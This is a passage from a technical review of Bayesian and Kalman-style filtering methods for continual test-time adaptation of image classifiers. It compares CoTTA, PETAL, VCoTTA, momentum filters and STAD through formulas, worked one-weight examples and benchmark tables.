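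4. Each student weight returns to its original value with a small probability, 0.01 on the CIFAR sets.

With two classes, the gradient of this loss with respect to the student's logit is $\pi-\pi'$, the student's probability minus the teacher's. This gradient is zero when the two agree, whereas TENT's gradient always pushes towards certainty. If the teacher is confidently wrong, the loss still trains the student towards the same mistake.

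On CIFAR-10-C, TENT had a mean error of 20.7%. The averaged teacher lowered it to 18.3%, the altered copies to 17.4% and the resets to 16.2%. The resets helped most late in the stream. On the contrast corruption, which came twelfth, they cut the error from 13.6% to 10.6%.

The experiment closest to the roadside camera used street scenes in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, with the cycle repeated ten times. The score was the overlap between predicted and true regions, where higher is better. TENT's score on fog fell from 69.0% in the first cycle to 61.8% in the tenth, while CoTTA's went from 70.9% to 70.8%.

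### Averaging weights is different from averaging predictions

CoTTA's teacher averages the weights of many parameter settings and then makes one prediction, whereas Bayesian model averaging averages the probabilities that the settings predict. When the logit is linear in the weights, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the logits, which gives confident settings more influence than averaging probabilities does.

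In a nonlinear network, averaging the weights of several models can give a prediction far from any of theirs. If the logit is the product $uv$ of two weights, the settings $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$ both give "truck" a probability of 0.98, but their average, $(0,0)$, gives 0.5. Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to the teacher or to other weight-averaged networks.

The settings that CoTTA averages lie along one path and are probably much closer together than these. Over short distances a network is roughly linear in its weights, so the teacher's logits should be close to the average of the students' logits. This helps to explain why the teacher provides steadier targets than the latest student would. The teacher still isn't an average over a posterior, because CoTTA weights each setting by when it occurred, not by how plausible it is.

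CoTTA averages predictions over altered copies of a picture. This can lower confidence when the predictions differ, but the model uses the same parameters for every copy.

### PETAL

Brahma and Rai (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation*, start from Zhou and Levine's posterior and replace the entropy of each prediction with its cross-entropy to the teacher's:

$$\log p(\theta\mid D,U)=\log q(\theta)-\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m H^{\mathrm{xe}}(y'_j,y_j)+\text{const}.$$

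Here $q$ is a SWAG-Diagonal Gaussian fitted to the training data and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new pictures. The $\log q$ term adds the same kind of penalty as in BACS for moving the student away from the training solution, and without it this is CoTTA's loss. The cross-entropy term comes from what Brahma and Rai call a partly data-driven prior, which is unusual because it depends on the teacher and so changes after every batch.

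PETAL also changes how it resets weights. After each step, it squares the gradient of the objective with respect to each weight. This gives a rough estimate of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the objective depends on that weight. On the CIFAR datasets, PETAL resets the 3% of weights with the smallest squared gradients to their original values. A weight that matters little for the current corruption, such as fog, may still hold a change made for an earlier one, and resetting it removes that change with little effect on the current predictions.

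PETAL uses $q$ as a penalty and to choose the starting point, but never samples a network from it. Its output is the teacher's pseudo-label, which is computed with one parameter setting.

In practice, Brahma and Rai multiply $\log q$ by a constant between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-12}$ and leave the mean cross-entropy unscaled, which amounts to a $\lambda$ of at least a million. Zhou and Levine used 10,000 on the CIFAR sets. The penalty can still matter because it sums over all the weights. If ten million weights each move ten standard deviations, $\log q$ falls by 500 million, which a multiplier of $10^{-9}$ reduces to 0.5. But Brahma and Rai chose the multiplier by its error on four other corruptions, so the width of the fitted posterior does not determine how strongly PETAL restrains the student. That width is also a rough estimate, based on five snapshots of the weights for the CIFAR networks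 and eight for ImageNet.

The table gives mean error (%) on the standard streams. The result for CoTTA without resets comes from Wang, Fink and colleagues, and the others come from Brahma and Rai.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoTTA, no resets | 17.4 | – |
| CoTTA | 16.29 | 32.48 |
| PETAL, no resets | 16.37 | – |
| PETAL, random resets | 16.16 | 31.62 |
| PETAL, Fisher resets | 15.95 | 31.46 |

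The penalty seems to have much the same effect as the resets. Without resets, PETAL's error is about a point lower than CoTTA's. When both use random resets, the difference on CIFAR-10-C is only 0.13 points, though that is still several times the standard deviation between runs.

Even these differences may not come entirely from the penalty. Fitting $q$ required training the CIFAR networks for five more epochs, and PETAL starts from the average of the weights over those epochs. CoTTA appears to start from the original network, since its results match those published for that network. On CIFAR-100-C, PETAL with random resets led CoTTA by an average of 1.3 points on the first three corruptions and 0.6 points on the last three. If the posterior mainly prevented errors from accumulating, the lead should grow along the stream. A better starting network would explain the pattern more simply, although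 the order of the corruptions may also contribute.

The gains in confidence are also hard to attribute. On CIFAR-100-C, NLL was 7.38 for TENT, 1.277 for CoTTA and 1.221 for PETAL with Fisher resets. Recomputing the statistics alone gave 1.394, so most of the improvement over TENT comes from avoiding its collapse. PETAL's further improvement of 0.056 over CoTTA came with about one point less error, different resets and the additional training. On ImageNet-C, NLL was 3.343 for CoTTA and 3.325 for PETAL. On a version of CIFAR-10-C whose severity rises and falls gradually, the Brier score was 0.159 for CoTTA and 0.158 for PETAL, a difference well within the variation between corruption orders.

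### Longer streams

After $n$ batches, the teacher's weights are

$$\theta'_n=\beta^n\theta_0+(1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^n\beta^{\,n-i}\theta_i ,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original network, $\theta_i$ the student after batch $i$ and $\beta=0.999$. The standard CIFAR stream has 150,000 pictures, or 750 batches of 200. Since $0.999^{750}\approx0.47$, nearly half of the teacher is still the original network when the usual experiment ends. After 20 passes through the same stream, the original's share is about $3\times10^{-7}$.

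Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) ran these longer tests in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*. They also tried a teacher that never changes ($\beta=1$), with the student making the predictions. The table shows accuracy (%) with batches of 64. CCC is a long stream of changing corruptions that doesn't repeat. The last column averages over these three streams and two others.

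| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 20 passes | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC | Average of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 56.5 | 18.0 | 16.8 | 36.4 |
| Recomputed statistics | 79.1 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 46.4 |
| CoTTA | 56.0 | 52.8 | 8.3 | 42.7 |
| PETAL | 56.3 | 36.8 | 13.1 | 41.1 |
| CoTTA, fixed teacher | 68.3 | 35.4 | 26.3 | 45.1 |
| PETAL, fixed teacher | 78.8 | 32.3 | 16.3 | 44.5 |

On CIFAR-10-C and CCC, CoTTA and PETAL ended up slightly or clearly worse than the network that never adapted. Sójka and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which wrong pseudo-labels damage the student, the damage carries over to the teacher, and the teacher's next pseudo-labels are worse. Updating the teacher more slowly only postpones the problem. With $\beta=0.9999$, CoTTA did very well on ImageNet-C over 20 passes, but over 100 passes it did far worse than the version with a fixed teacher.

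PETAL's posterior should have helped here, since it ties the student to the training solution however long the stream runs. It did help on average with batches of ten pictures, where PETAL reached 31.5% accuracy and CoTTA reached 16.9%. But PETAL's accuracy in that setting was 3.9% on ImageNet-C and 0.5% on CCC, so the posterior did not reliably restrain the student. With a fixed teacher, PETAL's average was slightly lower than CoTTA's at both batch sizes. Fixing the teacher also limits how far the student can adapt, and it lowered CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 17 points with the larger batches. None of these four versions matched the average accuracy of recomputed statistics at that batch size.

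### VCoTTA

When labelled tasks arrive one after another, a Bayesian learner can use the posterior from one task as the prior for the next. In *Variational Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Lyu, Du and colleagues (2024) argue that this is unsafe without labels. Errors in one batch distort the posterior, which becomes the next batch's prior and distorts the next posterior too. They call this prior drift. Their method, VCoTTA, mixes the drifting prior with a fixed one.

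Before deployment, a step called variational warm-up turns the trained network into a Bayesian one. It trains the network further on the labelled data with mean-field inference. The resulting Gaussian over the weights, $q_0$, is the source prior. The student $q$ is also a Gaussian over the weights, as is the teacher $\bar q$, whose means and standard deviations are moving averages of the student's. The prior for the next update is

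$$p_t(\theta)=a\,q_0(\theta)+(1-a)\,\bar q(\theta),\qquad a=\operatorname{mean}\frac{e^{H_0/\tau}}{e^{H_0/\tau}+e^{\bar H/\tau}} ,$$

where $H_0$ and $\bar H$ are the entropies of the source's and the teacher's predictions, $\tau$ is a temperature, and the mean runs over altered copies of the pictures. As printed, the formula favours whichever model is less confident. With $\tau=1$ and entropies of 1.2 for the source and 0.4 for the teacher, the source gets a weight of 0.69. Lyu and colleagues describe the entropies as a measure of confidence, so a minus sign may be missing. The printed version would at least move weight away from a teacher that had collapsed into confident mistakes.

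The student minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{SCE}}+a\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_0)+(1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\bar q),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{SCE}}$ is a symmetric cross-entropy: it adds the student's cross-entropy to the teacher to the teacher's cross-entropy to the student. The KL terms are an upper bound on the divergence from the mixture, which has no closed form. The bound changes what the prior does. Suppose a weight has mean 0 under the source and 1 under the teacher, all standard deviations are 0.1 and $a=0.5$. For a student that coincides with the source, the divergence from the true mixture is about 0.69, but the bound is 25. Halfway between the two means, where the mixture has almost no density, the bound is only 12.5. VCoTTA therefore pulls each weight towards a compromise between source and teacher, instead of letting it settle at one or the other.

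For prediction, Lyu and colleagues give the formula

$$p_t(y\mid x)=a\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,q_0(\theta)\,d\theta+(1-a)\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,\bar q(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

This is marginalisation over the mixed prior. According to the next sentence, however, "the model only uses the expectation to reduce the stochastic" when it predicts. If the expectation is the mean weights of each Gaussian, VCoTTA averages two predictions, one from the source network and one from the teacher. If it is the mean of the whole mixture, VCoTTA predicts with a single parameter setting. The description of the algorithm refers to a mixture of the source and teacher models, which slightly favours the first reading. Either way, the fitted standard deviations affect the predictions only through the updates, and the method doesn't average over the Gaussians as the formula requires.

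The table gives error (%), NLL and Brier score from Lyu and colleagues' own runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoTTA | 16.3 / 0.719 / 0.276 | 32.5 / 1.291 / 0.443 | 66.7 / 3.624 / 0.797 |
| PETAL | 16.2 / 0.590 / 0.246 | 31.5 / 1.227 / 0.433 | 67.1 / 3.639 / 0.802 |
| VCoTTA | 13.1 / 0.542 / 0.213 | 28.4 / 1.229 / 0.431 | 64.2 / 3.447 / 0.809 |

VCoTTA is clearly more accurate on the CIFAR sets. On ImageNet-C, its lead depends on the order of the corruptions. Over ten orders, its mean error was 62.8%, compared with 62.7% for PETAL, though VCoTTA's error varied less between orders.

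The evidence on confidence is mixed. On CIFAR-100-C, VCoTTA's error was three points lower than PETAL's but its NLL was the same, so its probabilities must be worse in some way that offsets the extra accuracy. On ImageNet-C, it had the lowest error but the highest Brier score. Lyu and colleagues report no ECE, so it's unclear whether VCoTTA is too confident or too cautious. The best evidence that a posterior can improve confidence without averaging comes from CIFAR-10-C, where PETAL's NLL was 0.13 lower than CoTTA's at almost the same error. That difference again includes the effect of PETAL's resets and possibly of its extra training.

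Most of VCoTTA's gain in accuracy depends on the warm-up. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was 13.1% with the warm-up and 17.1% without it, which is worse than CoTTA's. The warm-up supplies the standard deviations, but it is also extra training with noisy weights, which could make the network more robust before any adaptation. VCoTTA led CoTTA by 6.4 points on the first corruption, before the prior could drift much, and by 3.2 points on the last. Testing the warmed-up network without adaptation would help separate these explanations, but Lyu and colleagues give unadapted results only for the original network.

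Mixing the priors also lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C, which was 17.4% with the source prior alone, 16.3% with the teacher alone, 14.7% with equal weights and 13.1% with the entropy-based weights. This supports using a fixed anchor to counter prior drift, but it doesn't isolate the effect on learning, because the same weights appear in the prediction formula.

Lyu and colleagues could have tested averaging directly with VCoTTA by running the updates once, then predicting each batch both from the teacher's mean weights and from an average over networks drawn from the teacher's Gaussian. Neither they nor Brahma and Rai report such a comparison. The gains of both methods are therefore evidence, with the reservations above, for using a posterior to restrain updates, but they don't show whether averaging predictions over that posterior would have helped.

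### Distributions in later methods

Several recent methods are also described as Bayesian or involve distributions, but they use the distributions in different ways. *Bayesian Weight Enhancement with Steady-State Adaptation for Test-time Adaptation in Dynamic Environments* (Lee, 2025) models a distribution over the weights whose covariance changes as noisy gradients accumulate. It uses that covariance to adjust the learning rate, so the distribution again controls the updates. *BayesTTA* (2025), a method for vision-language models, fits a Gaussian to each class's embeddings and applies Bayes' theorem to find the probability of each class for a new image. Its posterior is over classes, and it has no distribution over network weights.

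*Not Every Correction Helps* (2026) does average over uncertain parameters on a changing stream, but the parameters are the centres of the classes among the embeddings. After evidence of total weight $\kappa$ for a class, its centre has an estimated mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma/\kappa$, where $\Sigma$ is the spread of embeddings around the centre. A plug-in prediction treats $m$ as exact. Averaging over the possible centres instead gives a Gaussian for a new embedding $z$ with a wider covariance:

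$$\int\mathcal N(z;c,\Sigma)\,\mathcal N(c;m,\Sigma/\kappa)\,dc=\mathcal N\bigl(z;\,m,\,(1+1/\kappa)\Sigma\bigr).$$

With $\kappa=1$ the covariance doubles, and with $\kappa=100$ it grows by 1%. The average is exact and needs no sampling, but it can't represent uncertainty about the network that produces the embeddings.

*Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) comes closer to averaging over networks. It trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs changes to another network's weights, to produce a distribution that several adapted models can be drawn from. It produces a new distribution for each query, so it doesn't test whether a distribution stays reliable as a stream goes on. Corrales and Ríos Insua argue for keeping a distribution throughout the stream and averaging predictions over it.

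## Filters that carry a distribution through the stream

In statistics, a filter is an algorithm that keeps a probability distribution over a changing quantity and updates it with each observation. The best-known example, the Kalman filter, represents the distribution as a Gaussian. In June 2026, Corrales and Ríos Insua published a framework that treats a classifier's parameters as the changing quantity and the unlabelled pictures as the observations. It is the most complete form of the Bayesian proposal because it carries a distribution from batch to batch and averages predictions over it.

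### One cycle of the filter

The filter starts from the source posterior, restricted to the parameters that will adapt. For each batch $\mathcal X_t$ it then does the following:

1. Let the parameters drift, which usually widens the distribution:

$$p(\theta_t\mid\mathcal X_{1:t-1})=\int p(\theta_t\mid\theta_{t-1})\,p(\theta_{t-1}\mid\mathcal X_{1:t-1})\,d\theta_{t-1}.$$

2. Reweight each parameter setting by its loss on the new pictures:

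$$p(\theta_t\mid\mathcal X_{1:t})\;\propto\;p(\theta_t\mid\mathcal X_{1:t-1})\,\exp\bigl(-\beta_t\,\ell(\mathcal X_t,\theta_t)\bigr).$$

3. Classify the batch by averaging the predictions over the result.

The second step is the Gibbs update, which can use any loss that needs no labels. TENT corresponds to using an entropy loss with a constant $\beta$ and no pull towards the source, and keeping only the best parameter setting after each batch. Corrales and Ríos Insua describe several other methods as special cases in the same way, and point out that all of them discard the covariance after every update.

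### How the parameters drift

The drift in the first step is a linear rule with Gaussian noise:

$$\theta_t=G\theta_{t-1}+c+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,Q_t).$$

If the previous distribution had mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the new one has mean $G\mu+c$ and covariance $G\Sigma G^\top+Q_t$. (The general formula in the paper leaves $G$ out of the covariance, but the formula for its first classification experiment includes it.)

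With $G=I$ and $c=0$, the parameters follow a random walk. The mean stays fixed and the variance grows by the same amount with every batch. This is the default when nobody knows which way the images will change.

Reversion to the source uses $G=\rho I$ and $c=(1-\rho)\mu_0$, where $\mu_0$ is the source mean and $\rho$ is slightly below 1. It suits the roadside camera because fog eventually lifts. With $\rho=0.99$ and no new evidence, any departure from the source halves every 69 batches. If each batch adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the total variance settles at $\sigma^2/(1-\rho^2)$ instead of growing without limit.

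Discounting sets the noise in proportion to the current covariance. One picks a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 and divides the covariance by it, so the added noise has to be

$$Q_t=\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,\Sigma_{t-1}.$$

The paper prints $(\delta-1)/\delta$, which would make the variance negative. The sign is a misprint, because the paper's text and a later formula both inflate the covariance by $1/\delta$. With $\delta=0.95$, the information from a batch loses 5% of its weight at each later step, so the filter has a memory of about 20 batches. If the pictures contribute no information, the variance grows 169-fold over 100 batches.

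The effect of the drift model depends on the starting distribution. Most published adaptation methods start from an ordinary trained network, which is a single point with zero covariance. Discounting divides the covariance by $\delta$, which leaves it at zero, so a filter that starts from a point and uses only discounting never moves. With a random walk the filter moves, but all of its spread comes from noise whose size the user chose. Corrales and Ríos Insua acknowledge that unlabelled pictures alone don't identify this size, and leave it as a hyperparameter.

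$G$ can also encode a trend or a daily cycle. They think this makes sense when the parameters have a direct physical meaning, which the weights of a deep network rarely do.

### Two Gaussian updates

The Gibbs update has no closed form for an entropy loss, so the framework approximates the result with a Gaussian. The simpler way is to replace the loss with a quadratic around the current mean. Let $\mu^-$ and $\Sigma^-$ be the mean and covariance after the drift, $g$ the gradient of the loss at $\mu^-$, and $C$ its matrix of second derivatives there (the curvature). Completing the square gives

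$$\Sigma_t^{-1}=(\Sigma^-)^{-1}+\beta C,\qquad \mu_t=\mu^--\beta\,\Sigma_t\,g .$$

The first formula adds the curvature of the loss to the precision (the inverse of the covariance), so the distribution narrows if the loss curves upwards around the mean and widens if it curves downwards. The second is a gradient step with the covariance as the learning rate, so uncertain parameters move further than well-determined ones.

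This update's weakness is that it uses the loss at only one point. Corrales and Ríos Insua warn that it can be overconfident when the loss is strongly non-convex, and offer a second update, Bayesian online natural gradient, from earlier work by Jones, Chang and Murphy. It fits the Gaussian by variational inference, but takes a single natural-gradient step per batch instead of running an optimisation loop. The formulas have the same form, except that averages of the gradient and the curvature over the distribution replace $g$ and $C$. If the model is conjugate, meaning the posterior has the same form as the prior, the single step is exact. Otherwise one usually estimates the averages from random draws.

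### One step by hand

Suppose a classifier has a single weight $w$, and its logit for "truck" over "car" is $\eta=wx$. After the drift, $w$ has the distribution $\mathcal N(1,1)$. An unlabeled picture with $x=2$ arrives, and the filter uses the entropy loss with $\beta=1$.

At the mean, the logit is 2 and the probability of "truck" is $\pi=0.881$. By the formula for the entropy gradient, $g=-x\,\eta\,\pi(1-\pi)=-0.42$. Differentiating again gives

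$$C=x^2\,\pi(1-\pi)\bigl[\eta(2\pi-1)-1\bigr]=4\times0.105\times0.523=0.22 .$$

The precision therefore rises from 1 to 1.22, so the variance falls to 0.82, and the mean moves to $1+0.82\times0.42=1.34$. The factor $\kappa$, which shrinks a logit according to its variance, turns the distributions before and after the update into averaged predictions. The probability of "truck" rises from about 0.78 to 0.86, even though the classifier received no label.

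A point estimate at the mean goes from 0.88 to 0.94. Averaging keeps the confidence lower and makes the update smaller in log-odds, which rise by 0.53 with averaging and 0.69 with the point estimate. Averaging doesn't stop the classifier from confirming its own guess.

With one weight, it's easy to compute the other updates numerically and compare them with the exact Gibbs posterior.

| | Mean of $w$ | Variance of $w$ | Averaged prediction | Prediction at the mean |
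| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the picture | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Gaussian update at the mean | 1.34 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Natural gradient, exact averages | 1.20 | 1.09 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Exact Gibbs posterior | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

About half of the rise in confidence comes from the approximation. Before the picture arrives, 16% of the distribution lies below zero, where the classifier outputs "car", and the entropy loss pushes those settings towards a more confident "car". The update at the mean leaves them out, while the natural gradient includes them and gives a result very close to the exact posterior. In both the exact posterior and the natural gradient's result, the distribution becomes slightly wider, whereas the update at the mean makes it narrower.

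The better approximation helps, but the exact posterior has the same tendency. After five identical pictures with no drift in between, the exact posterior gives "truck" an average probability of 0.92, compared with 0.95 for the Gaussian update and 0.98 for a plug-in prediction from the Gaussian's mean. All three are badly wrong if the pictures show a car.

### Why the posterior narrows

The bracket in the formula for $C$ is negative when the logit is between about −1.54 and 1.54, where the classifier's confidence is below 0.82. In this range the exact curvature widens the distribution. This seems sensible, since a picture the classifier is unsure about shouldn't make it more certain about its parameters, but it can make the update fail. For example, if $w$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and $x=2$, the curvature is exactly −1, which cancels the prior precision and makes the variance infinite.

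To avoid numerical problems, Corrales and Ríos Insua replace the curvature with an average of outer products of the gradients. With one weight and one picture, this average is $g^2$, which can't be negative, so the approximation can narrow the posterior but never widen it.

The two versions differ most for uncertain pictures. Suppose $w$ has mean 0.5 and variance 1, and $x=2$ again, so that the plug-in probability of "truck" is 0.73. The exact curvature is −0.42 and raises the variance to 1.73. The outer product is +0.15 and lowers it to 0.87. (For larger batches, the framework first subtracts the mean gradient of the batch. For a single picture this leaves zero, and the variance doesn't change.)

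The usual justification for the outer product is that, for a correct likelihood, it has the same expected value as the curvature of the negative log-likelihood. This argument doesn't apply here because an exponentiated entropy isn't a probability distribution over pictures, and in the example the outer product even has the wrong sign.

This matters because averaging lowers confidence only as long as the posterior has some width. With the outer product, each update tends to remove some of that width, whether the classifier was right or wrong about the pictures. Only the drift puts it back. Under discounting with a constant curvature $C$ for one weight, the variance settles where the two effects balance, at

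$$\frac{1-\delta}{\beta C}.$$

Choosing $\delta=0.99$ instead of 0.95 makes this five times smaller, and doubling $\beta$ halves it. Neither number comes from the stream, so the user largely determines how much averaging tempers the prediction in the long run.

### Evidence for the framework

Three of the four classification experiments in the paper use streams of points in a plane. The first uses logistic regression with a random walk for the intercept and weak reversion to the source for the other two weights. The second has two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons, and the third has three classes arranged like the blades of a pinwheel. Both the second and third use the natural-gradient update on polynomial features. The loss for the pinwheel is a Brier score, not entropy, and is computed on noisy copies of the features.

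In all three, plots show the decision boundary following the data while the predictions become more certain. On the half-moons, uncertainty stays high far from the observed points, as it should with a Gaussian over the weights. Corrales and Ríos Insua present the growing certainty as a sign that the filter is learning where the data lie. That may be true here, where the classes are well separated and the classifier starts out mostly right. But the worked example shows that certainty can also grow when the classifier is wrong, and they report no NLL, ECE or Brier score that could distinguish the two cases.

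The fourth experiment adapts a real network to each CIFAR-10-C corruption separately. Average accuracy was 0.56 without adaptation, 0.79 with recomputed normalisation statistics, 0.80 with TENT and 0.82 with the new method. However, this version of the method keeps no posterior. It discards the curvature from earlier batches, scales the gradient step by the curvature of the current batch, and predicts with a single parameter setting. It also replaces TENT's entropy loss with information maximisation, which rewards both confident predictions and an even spread of predictions over the classes. The two-point gain over TENT could come from the loss alone, and it isn't evidence about averaging over parameters.

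The paper concludes that model averaging and uncertainty estimation are crucial for performance on shifted data. Its experiments don't support this, because none of them compares an averaged prediction with a plug-in prediction from the same filter. On the toy streams, such a comparison would take almost no extra computation.

### Filters that treat the weights as noisy measurements

Earlier filters for online adaptation put the Bayesian machinery in a different place. In the method of Lee and Chang (2024), in *Continual Momentum Filtering on Parameter Space for Online Test-Time Adaptation*, ordinary gradient descent adapts the network, and the filter then treats the resulting weights $\theta_t$ as a noisy measurement of better, hidden weights. The hidden weights revert to the source weights $\theta_0$. With one scalar variance $\Sigma_t$ for all weights, each step is

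$$\mu_t=b_t\bigl[\alpha\mu_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\theta_0\bigr]+(1-b_t)\,\theta_t,\qquad b_t=\frac{r}{\alpha^2\Sigma_{t-1}+q+r},$$

where $q$ is the variance of the drift and $r$ that of the measurement. The variance then becomes $b_t(\alpha^2\Sigma_{t-1}+q)$. The next gradient step starts from a mixture of $\theta_t$ and $\mu_t$, and this mixture is a single setting, so the method doesn't average predictions.

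The formulas for $b_t$ and the variance don't depend on the images or the weights. With the default values for images ($\alpha=0.99$, $q=0.005$ and $r=0.995$), $b_t$ settles at about 0.94 within a few dozen steps. From then on, the filter is a moving average with a fixed rate and a slight pull towards the source, and it works the same way in fog as in sunshine. This is normal for a linear Kalman filter with fixed noise, but it means the variance can't show when the classifier is doing badly.

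The moving average is still useful, at least with Lee and Chang's preferred loss. Setting $q=0$ gives a fair comparison because it freezes the hidden weights at the source and changes nothing else. With the preferred loss, letting the hidden weights move lowered a vision transformer's average error over two datasets and two orderings from 46.9% to 45.4%, and it lowered the error on two other networks by about 1.8 points. With TENT's entropy loss, letting them move made the average error slightly worse on all three networks, raising it from 56.0% to 57.8% on the transformer. The filter seems to help only when the gradient steps it smooths are reasonably good.

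Their preferred loss builds on the soft likelihood ratio, which for two classes is $-\eta(2\pi-1)$. At a logit of 2, its gradient is more than five times as strong as that of the entropy. As confidence approaches 1, the entropy gradient fades to zero, while the gradient of the soft likelihood ratio stays close to 1 in magnitude. Corrales and Ríos Insua consider this an advantage because it helps prevent collapse. The persistent gradient is also a reason to check the adapted network's confidence, but Lee and Chang evaluated their filter by error rates, for both speech recognition and images.

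A second filter from the same year tracks the source weights along with the adapted ones. Lee and Chang (2024), in *Stationary Latent Weight Inference for Unreliable Observations from Online Test-Time Adaptation*, use it to find weights that have become locally unstable and move them back, so that errors don't spread.

Lee's steady-state adaptation, from 2025, addresses the fixed variance. It lets the covariance depend on the noise in the gradients, which changes with the stream. The roles are also reversed. The gradient step now supplies the drift, and the source weights act as the measurement. For a mean $m^-$ and covariance $P^-$ after the gradient step,

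$$m=m^-+A\,(\hat w_0-m^-),\qquad A=P^-(P^-+R)^{-1},$$

where $\hat w_0$ stands for the source weights and $R$ for the measurement noise. Noisy gradients increase $P^-$, and a larger $P^-$ strengthens the pull back to the source.

The algorithm then adjusts the learning rate to keep the covariance constant, taking smaller steps when the gradients are noisier. This is a sensible way to stabilise the weights, but a constant covariance gives little information about how uncertain a given prediction should be. Lee writes the integral that averages predictions over the weights, then replaces it in the next line with the prediction at the posterior mean. Lee's reported gains across datasets and architectures are therefore evidence for controlling the updates, as with PETAL.

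### Tracking class prototypes

An entropy loss does not model how images are generated, so its weight $\beta$ is arbitrary. Modelling the network's embeddings avoids this problem. *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2024) does so with a method called STAD. STAD adapts only the network's last layer, where each class's weight vector serves as a prototype, the centre of that class's cluster of embeddings.

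The prototypes drift a little between batches. Each new embedding comes from one of the clusters, and the method doesn't know which. For every batch it alternates between two calculations:

1. Given the prototypes, compute the probability that each embedding belongs to each class.
2. Given those probabilities, update the distribution over each prototype, using the embeddings in the batch and the prototypes at neighbouring times.

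The method also re-estimates how common each class is. The mean of each prototype's distribution then becomes the weight vector for that class. Because the classifier predicts with these point estimates, uncertainty about the prototypes affects how they move but does not directly affect how confident the classifier is.

The Gaussian version is a mixture of Kalman filters and needs large matrices. The other, lighter version scales every embedding to length 1 and uses the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere with a single concentration parameter.

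Schirmer and colleagues tested STAD on changes that unfold over years. In one test, they trained a classifier to predict the recorded gender in American school portraits from 1930 to 1969, then tested it on portraits from 1970 to 2013. Accuracy was 81.3% without adaptation, 84.5% with TENT, and 85.5% and 86.2% with the two versions of STAD. When the portraits arrived sorted by class, TENT fell to 70.5% and STAD stayed above 84%. Methods that compute normalisation statistics from each batch do badly on such streams because a batch no longer represents all the classes.

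The order reverses on artificial corruptions, where TENT does better than STAD. As the severity of CIFAR-10-C corruptions increased in stages, STAD averaged 77.0% accuracy, compared with 73.5% without adaptation and 87.6% for TENT. Moving the prototypes can't repair embeddings that noise has already distorted, so STAD would be a poor choice for sudden fog.

The best evidence for carrying information through time comes from removing STAD's drift model, so that each batch starts afresh. On the portraits, this cut accuracy from 85.5% to 61.0% for one version and from 86.2% to 57.8% for the other. But it removes both the memory of earlier prototypes and the distribution over them. T3A, which keeps running averages of embeddings as prototypes but no distribution, reached 83.5%. T3A differs from STAD in other ways too, but its result suggests that most of the 24 to 28 point drop comes from losing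 the memory.

Schirmer and colleagues report accuracy but no calibration measure, so STAD's confidence could fall anywhere in an unusually wide range. They show that, under equal class frequencies, classifying by cluster is the same as dividing the logits by a temperature of $1/\kappa_{\text{ems}}$, where $\kappa_{\text{ems}}$ is the concentration of the clusters. They set the concentration to 100 or 1,000 depending on the dataset. Suppose an embedding has a similarity of 0.60 to the "truck" prototype and 0.57 to the "car" prototype. The probability of "truck" is then 0.95 with a concentration of 100, and practically 1 with a concentration of 1,000. The paper's formula for adapted predictions leaves out this factor and gives 0.51. The prediction is "truck" in all three cases, so accuracy can't show which probability is right.

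Several later methods for vision-language models also describe each class by a Gaussian. *BayesTTA* addresses gradual change and, according to its abstract, entropy becomes an unreliable measure of confidence as the images drift. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) updates the class means gradually, without gradient steps.

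The table compares the main filters.

| Filter | What the distribution covers | What updates it | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrales and Ríos Insua, general framework | Adapted parameters | Loss on the pictures | Average over the distribution |
| Corrales and Ríos Insua, CIFAR-10-C version | Nothing (a single point) | Loss on the pictures | One setting |
| Lee and Chang, momentum filter | Hidden, smoothed weights | Weights after each gradient step | One setting |
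| Lee, steady-state adaptation | Adapted weights | Gradient steps and source weights | Posterior mean |
| Schirmer and colleagues, STAD | Class prototypes | Embeddings of the pictures | Posterior mean |

### Filters on streams with labels

The same method is far more trustworthy with labels. Suppose the classifier in the worked example is given the picture's label and uses the ordinary log loss. The variance falls to 0.70 whichever label it is given, so a label narrows the posterior even more than the entropy did. But the mean now depends on the label. The averaged probability of "truck" rises from 0.78 to 0.83 if the label is "truck" and drops to 0.42 if it is "car".

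The unlabelled picture raised it to 0.86, more than a label confirming the guess would have. With $\beta=1$, the entropy gradient is larger than the gradient from a confirming label whenever the classifier's confidence is above about 0.78, so a confident guess counts as stronger evidence than a label confirming it.

Filters that learn from labels can also predict by averaging. In *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation*, Wright, Jing and colleagues (2026) keep a Gaussian over all the weights of a small network. To predict, they pass means and covariances through its layers. When the label arrives, a backward pass updates the weights without gradient descent. On half-moons that rotated abruptly every 500 points, the method averaged 92.2% accuracy when predicting each point before seeing its label. It also recovered from the rotations better than a standard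 network.

More accurate predictions didn't always come with better uncertainty, even with labels. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, the full covariance gave a lower error than an older method with simpler covariances (0.082 against 0.117), but its NLL was worse (−4.79 against −5.71). On a second simulation, the full covariance did better on both measures. Wright and colleagues also point out that their updates assume a fixed target and include no principled model of drift. Their theory therefore doesn't cover the moving targets on which the method did well.

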